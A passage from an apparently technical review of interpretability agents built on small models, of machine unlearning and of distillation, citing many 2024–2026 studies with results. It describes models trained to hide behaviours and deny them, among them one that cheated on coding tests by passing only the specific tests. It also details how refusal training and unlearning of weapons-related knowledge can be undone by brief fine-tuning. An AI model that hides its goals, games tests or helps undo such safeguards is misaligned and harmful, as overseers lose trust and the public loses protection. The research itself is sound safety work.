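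| Descriptions of components | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best explanations of the small transformers, but here it got most of the components wrong. It often assumed that a component whose activations were related to the answer helped produce it.

Claude avoided this mistake by testing its first plausible explanation and revising it. It first proposed that one attention head was the main carrier of the third number. When it disabled the head, Llama added as accurately as before, so Claude proposed that the head was a backup. It then disabled the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell further than when it disabled only those two, as expected if the head was a backup.

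Ten components are too few to rank the frontier models, but the reversal shows that results on tiny circuits may not carry over to ordinary models. We therefore don't know how well an agent with a small backbone would do on Llama.

### Circuits the backbone has read about

Researchers could instead test agents on circuits that people have already explained, but language models may have read the explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuit-analysis tasks from published papers. GPT-5 judged how well the agent's explanations matched the published ones, and by this measure the agent looked competitive with the experts.

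Two of the tasks concern how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit behind this behavior is one of the best known in interpretability. When the researchers asked Claude about it without giving it experimental results, Claude listed the attention heads by layer and number and gave the role of each. During the analysis itself, Claude never said it recognized the task, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and its answers contained mistakes, so there was no obvious sign that it knew the published answer.

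For other circuits, Claude did not recall the paper but could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task. For example, a model that has to find which object is in which box must look up the box and retrieve its contents. When there are only a few likely mechanisms, a model with broad prior knowledge can do well without learning anything from its experiments.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the originals:

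(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Claude saw the real results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Its accuracy hardly changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell sharply. Claude must have been using the experimental results, because pure noise would not have lowered its accuracy if it had relied on memory alone. It is less clear why accuracy held steady at lower noise levels. Claude may have filled gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible.

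The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, but did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once. Either the extra experiments contributed little, or comparing final answers with published ones could not detect their contribution. Published answers can also be wrong. One paper describes an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

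Tests on published circuits probably exaggerate the advantage of frontier models. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, which helps much less with a circuit that nobody has explained. Haklay and colleagues tested only one backbone, so the size of the effect is unknown. Memorization is unlikely to explain much of Qwen's deficit in HyVE, because Khan and colleagues left out the two Mary-and-John tasks and took their answers from the programs.

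Haklay and colleagues suggest a way to grade agents without relying on published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a correct grouping should put interchangeable heads together. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, the experts' groups scored 0.21 on this test, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The test checks the grouping but not the explanation. Researchers could still use it to compare agents built on small and frontier models, using circuits that appear in neither model's training data.

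### Evidence that an agent does not use

A specialized tool that finds the evidence might make up for a weaker agent. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench*, with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Haiku could chat with each model and, in most tests, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run succeeded if any was right.

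Three of the tools change how Haiku can prompt the target. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With prefilling, Haiku writes the first words of the target's answer. Each tool also has an automated version, in which another copy of Haiku writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the software runs them all.

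| Tool | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The three prompting tools, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |

The automated tools used no stronger model than the investigator. Haiku could write useful prompts when that was its only task, but as an investigator it seldom did. In two-thirds of the runs where manual text completion was available, Haiku never used it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

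Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce the right evidence without the agent finding the answer. One of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A sparse autoencoder provided a strong clue by finding features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku responded with general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating.

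Some tools lowered Haiku's overall success rate. It fell to 30.9% when Haiku had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. The summaries helped on a model that gives in to users who are wrong, where Haiku found the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But on a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37 of 64 runs, because it pursued ideas from the summaries instead of exploring. Steering the target toward honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and Haiku investigated those.

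Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easier targets. On models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they lowered it slightly on models with stronger training. In one of the best cases, Haiku found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

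A developer who wants to use a weaker agent should therefore build a tool that generates varied inputs, runs them and filters the results, leaving the agent a short list of evidence to interpret. Better tools will not fix every mistake, because Haiku sometimes misread evidence that was already explicit. For example, one Petri summary described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and Haiku mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help, but they did not run the same tests with one. As a result, AuditBench cannot show how much of the gap is due to Haiku's size.

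Another design puts the evidence in the agent's first message, so the agent cannot forget to use it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), that message contains words decoded from the target's activations and examples of steered text. The agent then has a limited number of turns to question the target and the original model from before fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than prompting alone did, though narrowly fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to read.

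A tool that does well on one task may not help on another. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026), agents predicted how editing a model's prompt would change its behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation.

### Routine steps and long plans

Much of an agent's work consists of simple steps, which a small model may handle well. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 16 open-weight models, from 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The models looked up records, compared them and submitted decisions in a small simulated database. The last column of the table gives the smallest open-weight model whose success rate was above 70% at the low end of its margin of error.

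| What the task requires | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Smallest reliable open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% | Qwen3 0.6B |
| One tool call | 100% | 98% | Granite 4 3B |
| Two calls, where the second uses the first result | 73% | 82% | Qwen3.5 2B |
| Choosing the next step according to a result | 53% | 51% | None |
| Combining sources and resolving conflicts | 40% | 42% | None |
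| A long plan with constraints throughout | 0% | 10% | None |

Gemma and GPT-5 both scored about 60% overall. With only 45 paired runs per level, the differences on the three middle rows could be due to chance. GPT-5 was clearly better at long plans, but it still failed at 90% of them. GPT-5 is also from 2025, so this comparison is weak evidence of the size of the gap between Gemma and current frontier models.

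In interpretability work, fetching the texts that most activate a feature takes one tool call. Writing a test sentence and measuring the feature's activation on it takes a short chain of steps. When an experiment contradicts a hypothesis, the agent has to choose its next step based on the result, which no open model did reliably in AgentFloor. AgentFloor's tasks involve no interpretability or programming, so the comparison is rough, but it fits what happened to Qwen in HyVE.

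The two models failed at long plans in different ways. GPT-5 most often stopped after a few successful calls or wrote a plan without carrying it out. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its attempts and called tools that did not exist in another 36%. When Karmakar and Chatterjee doubled GPT-5's step limit on the ten tasks at the two hardest levels, it did better on only one and never used the extra steps on the other nine. A higher limit for Gemma might only lead to more calls to nonexistent tools.

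Telling a small model to be more methodical can make it perform worse. When Karmakar and Chatterjee instructed four open models to plan, then act, then submit an answer, all four did worse. Ministral 8B's success rate fell by 33 percentage points because it often wrote a plan and stopped there. HyVE should prevent this failure because its software moves the backbone model from one stage to the next, but this did not improve Qwen's plans.

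### What a cheaper agent saves

Gemma cost a third as much as GPT-5 per successful AgentFloor task on a rented GPU, and about a fifteenth as much on the researchers' own Mac. The savings in HyVE were smaller. Khan and colleagues paid $147.55 to run the full benchmark with Claude, $77.47 with GPT-5.4 and $33.81 with Gemini. Qwen needed about 10 GPU-hours, which would cost $25 at the $2.50 an hour that Karmakar and Chatterjee assume for a model of its size.

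With Qwen, HyVE described about 21 of the 84 tasks correctly, so each correct answer would cost about $1.19. With Gemini, it got about 70 right at $0.48 each. The small model would be cheaper to run but more than twice as expensive per correct answer, and someone would also need time to find the 63 or so wrong ones.

### Newer backbones and trained agents

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* also compares backbones. Each model described a feature, then tested and revised its description up to four times. A revised version ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages are weak evidence that revision helped, or that stronger models learn more from their experiments. If all four revisions were exactly as good as the original, one of them would still rank first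 80% of the time by chance, though the chance level is lower when the agent stops early. Claude's figure also comes from only 60 features, compared with 1,600 for GPT-4o mini.

More recent open-weight models have done well on a related task. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studies records of other AI agents at work and explains why they fail. Some of its agents propose hypotheses from a sample of the records, and others test each hypothesis on the full collection. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, preferred the reports written with GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, to those written with Opus 4.6 itself.

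A coding agent then used the reports to improve the failing agents. On spreadsheet tasks, the GLM reports led to a success rate of 83%, between the 80% and 88% from two trials with Opus. On longer professional tasks, the GLM reports raised the number solved from about 31 of 144 to 34, while the Opus reports raised it to 42. However, the Opus reports cost about $174 each and the GLM reports about $19. With spending limited to $25 or $50 per report, Opus also reached only 34. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, another open model, the number fell to 27, below the original 31 or so.

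These differences come from single trials on the longer tasks, and the system reads text records rather than activations. Open-weight models can also be large or general-purpose. Still, the results suggest that Qwen3-Coder's failures in HyVE may not be typical of newer open models, and that which open model is used can matter as much as whether the model is open or closed.

Fine-tuning might close more of the gap, as it did for writing descriptions. In one example that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an investigator to find prompts that make a target model behave in a specified harmful way. This job is narrower than HyVE's because the behaviour to look for is specified from the start, and success is easy to recognize in the target's output. A similar reward for an agent that explains circuits would have to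 favour both hypotheses that follow from the evidence and experiments that could refute those hypotheses. Khan and colleagues' human annotators often disagreed about whether an experiment could refute a hypothesis, so an automatic reward for this would be hard to build. Training a small agent on a larger one's investigations would avoid the need for such a reward, but the small agent would also learn the larger one's mistakes.

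## What fine-tuning and unlearning leave in the weights

Fine-tuning can make a small model a good explainer, and it might also make it a better agent. Whether it makes the model less dangerous depends on what happens to the abilities the new task doesn't use.

### Abilities that explainer training leaves in place

When a model is trained to describe neurons, its loss falls as its descriptions improve, whether or not it forgets virology. Some forgetting may happen anyway, because the training changes weights that other abilities depend on. But a model that no longer answers ordinary questions may still have the knowledge to do so.

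The models trained to predict their own behaviour kept most of their general knowledge. Even a large fall in test scores would be weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed, because a little more training may restore the scores.

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught language models the email addresses of people in the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails, and then trained the models on Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. GPT-2 Medium could still give 42 of 100 test addresses. After the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on the model's own guesses at addresses, without giving it any correct answers, the model recalled 63. A copy that had never seen the 100 addresses got 13 right both with and without the same adapter. The Wikipedia training had therefore made some addresses harder to recall without erasing them. The effect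 was much weaker when the researchers paired names with arbitrary answers, so it partly depends on regular patterns such as those in company email addresses.

Removing a LoRA adapter immediately restores all the model's original abilities. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) treats this as an advantage. It puts the unlearning in an adapter that contains about 0.2% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, so a developer can remove it if something goes wrong, but so can anyone else who has the files. Merging the adapter into the weights would prevent this, but it would make little difference if the original model is available to download.

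Developers also use narrow fine-tuning to make models refuse dangerous questions. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such training holds. The researchers used WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. With four options per question, guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scored 64.4% on the biology questions before refusal training and 27.9% after it. The researchers then trained the model on 10 examples of harmless text, and its score rose to 57.0%.

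Training an explainer could weaken refusals in the same way. This may be why the Qwen oracle described earlier was more open about politically sensitive subjects than the original model.

### Three unlearning objectives

Unlearning adds a term to the loss that is meant to damage the chosen ability, and most methods balance it against a second term that protects everything else. One of the simplest is gradient difference, which minimizes

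L = α × L_retain − L_forget

L_retain and L_forget are the model's ordinary losses on the retain set and the forget set. Each is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. The number α sets the weight of the retain set. Because L_forget has a minus sign, training makes the forget set less likely. If p for one of its tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.01, that token's loss rises from 0.69 to 4.6, which lowers L.

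This loss has no floor. As p approaches zero, −log p grows without limit, so training can continue long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text and can damage its other abilities. Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by replacing −L_forget with

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a whole forget-set answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive number that controls how sharply the term levels off. When p is far below p₀, the term is close to zero, so lowering p further gains little.

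The maximum entropy method makes the model as uncertain as possible about the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe its objective as

L = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from giving every token the same probability. It is the average of log V − H, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With a vocabulary of four words, a model certain of the next word has entropy 0 and loss log 4, or about 1.39, while a model that gives each word a probability of 0.25 has entropy 1.39 and loss 0. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' version, a token no longer affects training once its entropy reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum. This avoids further changes to weights that the model may also need for the retain set.

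Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations instead of predictions. Its objective is

L = average of ‖h_f − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h_r − h_r⁰‖²

In the first term, h_f is the model's activation at a chosen layer when it reads forget-set text, u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c sets the size of the target activation. Training pushes the activations for all forget-set text toward the same meaningless point. In the second term, h_r is the activation for retain-set text and h_r⁰ is the original model's activation for the same text, so any change raises the loss. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the subject is virology, and nearly normal input otherwise.

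In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge, such as gradient difference and NPO, from methods intended to suppress it, such as RMU. They also note growing evidence that methods intended for removal often only suppress knowledge.

### The return of removed knowledge

Much of that evidence dates from 2024. Łucki and colleagues compared refusal training with RMU and NPO on the biology part of WMDP. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy, which started at 64.4%.

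| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After further training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

RMU, then a leading method, was undone more completely than refusal training. The result in the last row is especially clear evidence of suppression. It was obtained without changing the weights, so the knowledge had to be there already.

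Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates hidden knowledge from knowledge the test supplies. They collected facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. A model that had lost the facts should do badly on those 157, because the retraining did not include them.

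They calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method that left other abilities mostly intact. The rate overstates recovery somewhat because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 64%, a rate of 88% means the retrained model scores about 56%. Guessing gives 25%, so the retrained model has regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. On the historical dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to ruin performance on the retain set.

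Deeb and Roger got different results for facts they had recently taught the model by fine-tuning, which were the birth years of invented people. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birth years reached an accuracy of up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods can have left little of the knowledge in place. Tests on newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge acquired in pretraining, such as virology.

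More precise methods have not fixed this. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) introduced K-FADE, which estimates how changes to the weights would affect the model's output on the retain set and chooses those that affect it least. The paper compared K-FADE with RMU and with ELM, which steers the model toward harmless, fluent answers. All three lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.3% to about 30%, and K-FADE disturbed the model's answers to ordinary instructions the least.

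Nearly all the lost accuracy came back after 200 steps of further training. For RMU and ELM, training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore the original score. K-FADE held up better when trained on Wikipedia, but not when trained on harmless biology papers. McKinney and colleagues conclude that their method does not protect a model whose weights are public.

Harmless training data can restore unlearned knowledge even when the data covers a different subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They took a model fine-tuned on questions about 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn 10 of them. The test was whether it could still give those authors' full names. They then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. One set included the forgotten authors' names and asked for details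 such as their birthplaces and jobs. The other asked for the full names of different authors.

The second set restored many more of the forgotten names than the first. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term), the first set restored none of the names, while the second needed only a few updates to restore them. In another test, nonsense filler text restored Harry Potter answers roughly as well as text about Harry Potter did. Paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning made the forgotten material much less likely to return.

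### Why a little training is enough

One explanation is that unlearning changes a model's outputs without changing much of what produces them. Lee and colleagues tested this by training one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions were almost identical to those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, it had unlearned Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same with models that had learned multiplication and division.

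A new model trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model did not have this head start, a result that matters for distillation.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the variation in those activations lies along a few directions that many different texts share. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Changes along the minor directions lasted longer. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

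1 − exp(−k × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. If k × σ² × T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3% in the same number of steps. The shared directions also help explain why unrelated text can restore virology, since training on almost any text moves the activations along them.

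### Methods that report more resistance

Xiao and colleagues used this result to design a method that removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with an earlier technique that removes such directions from each weight update. The table shows results on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, using Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some questions and tests it on others. MLP Breaking is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of a model's MLP layers away from their original directions. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

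| Method | MMLU | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | not tested |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with both changes | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with the earlier technique | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both changes | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination lost almost nothing on MMLU and regained less than six points. Most of the improvement came from the earlier technique. Adding the new method to RMU alone lowered accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

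Two other recent papers also report methods that make unlearned knowledge harder to recover. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used NPO to unlearn WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B, then trained the model on 60 examples from the forget set. Accuracy rose to 63% with NPO alone but reached only 36% with the new method. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports less recovery when each update treats a weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately.

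These figures hold for the attacks the researchers tried. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning. They searched more widely over training settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Sixty examples is also little training compared with what an attacker could use or what an explainer needs.

### Whether relearning tests teach the answers

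A test that trains a model may add knowledge to it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this makes many reports of failed unlearning unreliable. They trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious authors in a dataset created after the model's release. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of those authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns in the questions that helped it guess.

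Scores also depend on the format of the test. A multiple-choice test can count the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, or it can compare the probabilities of the full answers. After relearning, unlearned models scored nearly as well as the original by the first method, but NPO models in particular did not when full answers were compared. An adversarial prompt found by Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% when the model picked letters, but Feng and colleagues measured only 26.3% when it had to write out its answers.

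They also calculated that the prompt was long enough to contain the answers. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits of information. However, Łucki and colleagues optimized the prompt on only six questions, so it probably did not contain the answers to the rest.

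Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that it fails every test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B that gained 16.5 percentage points on the removed material after relearning, while its general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. Relearning had partly repaired a broken model, so the gain on the removed material was not evidence of hidden weapons knowledge.

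These are good reasons to distrust a single accuracy figure, but they do not explain the main results. Wikipedia articles are very unlikely to teach a model nearly all the WMDP biology answers it has lost. A model cannot work out the full name of one invented author from the names of others, so Yoon and colleagues' results are also hard to explain as new learning. In Xiao and colleagues' table, the same kind of retraining brought the RMU model to 54.6% and the most resistant one to 31.6%. If the training questions had taught the answers to the test questions, both models should have improved, unless the resistant model had also become worse at learning.

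### Telling recovery from fresh learning

The clearest test of whether training recovers knowledge left in the weights is to give the same training to a model that never had that knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues' adapter added 21 correct addresses in the model that had once learned them and none in the one that had not, so the training data alone cannot explain the difference. Deeb and Roger made the same kind of comparison with a model that had never seen the birth years, which scored 31.2%, and Lee and colleagues made it with an English-only model.

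For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the comparison requires an expensive second model, trained from scratch without the relevant data. Without one, researchers can keep the training and test facts independent, or retrain on text that contains none of the answers. They should also track general accuracy to detect the kind of repair seen in TRIAGE, and ask for written answers as well as multiple-choice letters. Feng and colleagues propose that testers state how much information the test could have added to the model.

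Skills are harder to test in this way than facts. Deeb and Roger point out that programming is hard to divide into parts so independent that practising one does not help with another. Researchers can still compare how fast two models learn the skill, as Lee and colleagues did with multiplication. But if an unlearned model becomes a good programmer after extensive training, that alone is not evidence that it had kept the skill.

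### Turning an unlearned model into an explainer

No published study appears to have tested removing weapons-related biology from an open model and then training that model to explain features, so what would happen to the removed knowledge can only be inferred from the experiments above.

The second stage would closely resemble a relearning attack, though unintentionally. The activation oracles described earlier trained on a million examples, most of which required them to reproduce pieces of ordinary text. That is far more training than the 200 steps on Wikipedia that restored knowledge removed by RMU and ELM. Training only an adapter would not necessarily prevent this, since Łucki and colleagues restored most of the removed knowledge using LoRA, the kind of adapter the oracles use. At least some of the biology knowledge is therefore likely to return, unless one of the more resistant methods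 withstands much longer training than its designers have reported.

The training examples could also contain the removed material. An explainer has to read texts about viruses to describe a feature that responds to names of viruses. The developer could leave such features out of training, but the Wikipedia results suggest this would not be enough. The explainer would also get no practice on the features a safety researcher might most want to understand.

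If the unlearning did hold, the explainer might do badly on those features. McKinney and colleagues found that RMU and K-FADE made Zephyr-7B produce gibberish in response to some texts about viruses or hacking. ELM caused fewer extreme failures, but it made the model worse at programming, and the model gave irrelevant answers to simple C programs. That would be a serious fault in an interpretability agent, which has to write code for its experiments.

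An activation reader works well partly because its activations resemble those of the target model, but RMU is designed to change the reader's activations on the forget set. Inserting the target's activation for a passage on virology might then give the reader an input that its later layers no longer handle normally.

The replacement activations can have side effects too. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one representing a concept. Zephyr-7B originally recognized 82.5% of negative film reviews, which fell to 77.1% with a random direction and 43.9% with a direction for positive sentiment. A developer could also use this effect deliberately, since a direction for truthfulness raised the model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 55.0% to 62.3%. But an explainer whose judgment of sentiment has shifted would give misleading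 descriptions of features related to sentiment.

The developer could avoid some of these problems by training the explainer first and unlearning last, with examples of good explanations in the retain set. Explainer training could then no longer undo the unlearning. But the developer would have to decide what to do with explanations of biology features. Including them in the retain set might preserve some of the knowledge the developer wants to remove, while using them in the forget set would train the explainer to explain those features badly.

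A third possibility is to unlearn, train the explainer and then apply the unlearning again. McKinney and colleagues tried something close to this with ordinary fine-tuning. They saved the change that unlearning had made to the original model and added it to a fine-tuned version:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This lowered accuracy on WMDP biology again, even for models trained directly on the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE. It takes very little computation because it requires no new unlearning. Whether a model could still write good explanations afterwards is unknown. The method also works only for a developer who keeps control of the weights, because a user who has them can train the model once more. However, a main reason to use a small explainer is that anyone can download and run it.

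Removing an adapter undoes the training stored in it. If the unlearning is in the main weights and the explainer training is in an adapter, removing the adapter leaves the unlearned model. If the unlearning is in the adapter, as in BLADE, removing it restores the dangerous abilities.

A developer could test any of these orders by measuring WMDP accuracy in the original model and again after unlearning, after explainer training and after a deliberate attempt at relearning. Giving the original model the same explainer training would show how much of any change comes from that training alone. The developer would also need to score explanations of features related to the removed subject separately from the others, because a good average could hide complete failure on the biology features.

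Such a test would still cover only part of the risk from an interpretability agent, because WMDP measures knowledge and most of the results above concern facts, not skills such as programming and designing experiments.

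## Distilling a smaller backbone, and what is left behind

Fine-tuning and unlearning both start from weights that already contain the unwanted knowledge, but distillation can start from random weights. A student model that starts this way gets all of its abilities from training, so in principle a developer could pass on the skill of explaining features and leave the rest of the teacher's abilities behind.

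### Learning from text or from probabilities

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary examples. Transluce's 8-billion-parameter explainer learned this way from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. The teacher can be a closed model, because the developer needs only its written answers.

If the teacher's output probabilities are available, the student can learn from those instead. At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student trains to match them. A common loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over all positions:

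D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that a description begins "This feature is active on" and that only three words can follow. The teacher gives "deadlines" 0.7, "dates" 0.2 and "times" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The divergence is

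0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.10

and it falls to 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. A written answer would have contained only one of the three words. The probabilities also show that "dates" was a reasonable second choice, so the student gets more information from each example.

Reverse KL swaps the two models in the formula, so it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used it for on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position, so the student trains on the kind of text it produces.

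A student can match its teacher's accuracy and still lose other qualities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student may keep the teacher's style of answering but not its uncertainty, and that ordinary test scores do not reveal the loss. An explainer with this fault would confidently describe features that its teacher would have called unclear.

### Small agents trained on a larger agent's work

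An agent's work also includes tool calls and their results. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, recorded Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as it answered questions by searching Wikipedia and running Python code. Each record is a series of steps, and each step has a thought (r), an action (a) and an observation, such as a search result. The researchers trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to minimize

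L = −Σ log p_S(r_t, a_t | x, everything before step t)

where x is the question and the sum covers all the steps. The student reads the observations, but the loss leaves them out because they come from the tools, and an agent has no need to learn to write its own search results.

The training set had 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems. The teacher attempted each one once, and the researchers discarded the attempts that ended in wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests, six of them from question sets the students had not trained on. The last column is for students that learned only from the teacher's written reasoning, without tools.

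| Student | Agent before training | Agent after distillation | With two refinements | Written reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.8% | 19.2% | 21.9% | 13.6% |
| 1.5B | 7.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 21.2% |
| 3B | 21.2% | 33.6% | 36.6% | 27.7% |
| 7B | 36.5% | 39.9% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

The teacher scored 46.0% as an agent. One refinement made the teacher begin each record with a planning step, because it tended to start calculating at once when acting as an agent. The other had the student write eight versions of each action. The software threw out any code that failed and chose an action with the most common result.

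The smallest students gained most, probably because they still had to learn how to use the tools. Before training, most of them often wrote code that would not run. Kang and colleagues say their method does not directly improve a student's core reasoning. That is a serious limit for interpretability, because Qwen3-Coder's failures in HyVE came mainly from unsupported hypotheses and weak experiments, and less from broken code. The smaller students also searched less often and tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer.

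No published study appears to have distilled an interpretability agent in this way. Choosing which records to keep would be harder than in mathematics, because most circuits have no known correct explanation. The small transformers that Khan and colleagues used to test HyVE do have known explanations, so a developer could keep only the records in which a frontier agent described a component correctly. But a correct description can be a guess. Claude Code sometimes named a circuit's task without loading the model, and a student model trained on such records would learn to skip the experiments.

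### Passing on one skill alone

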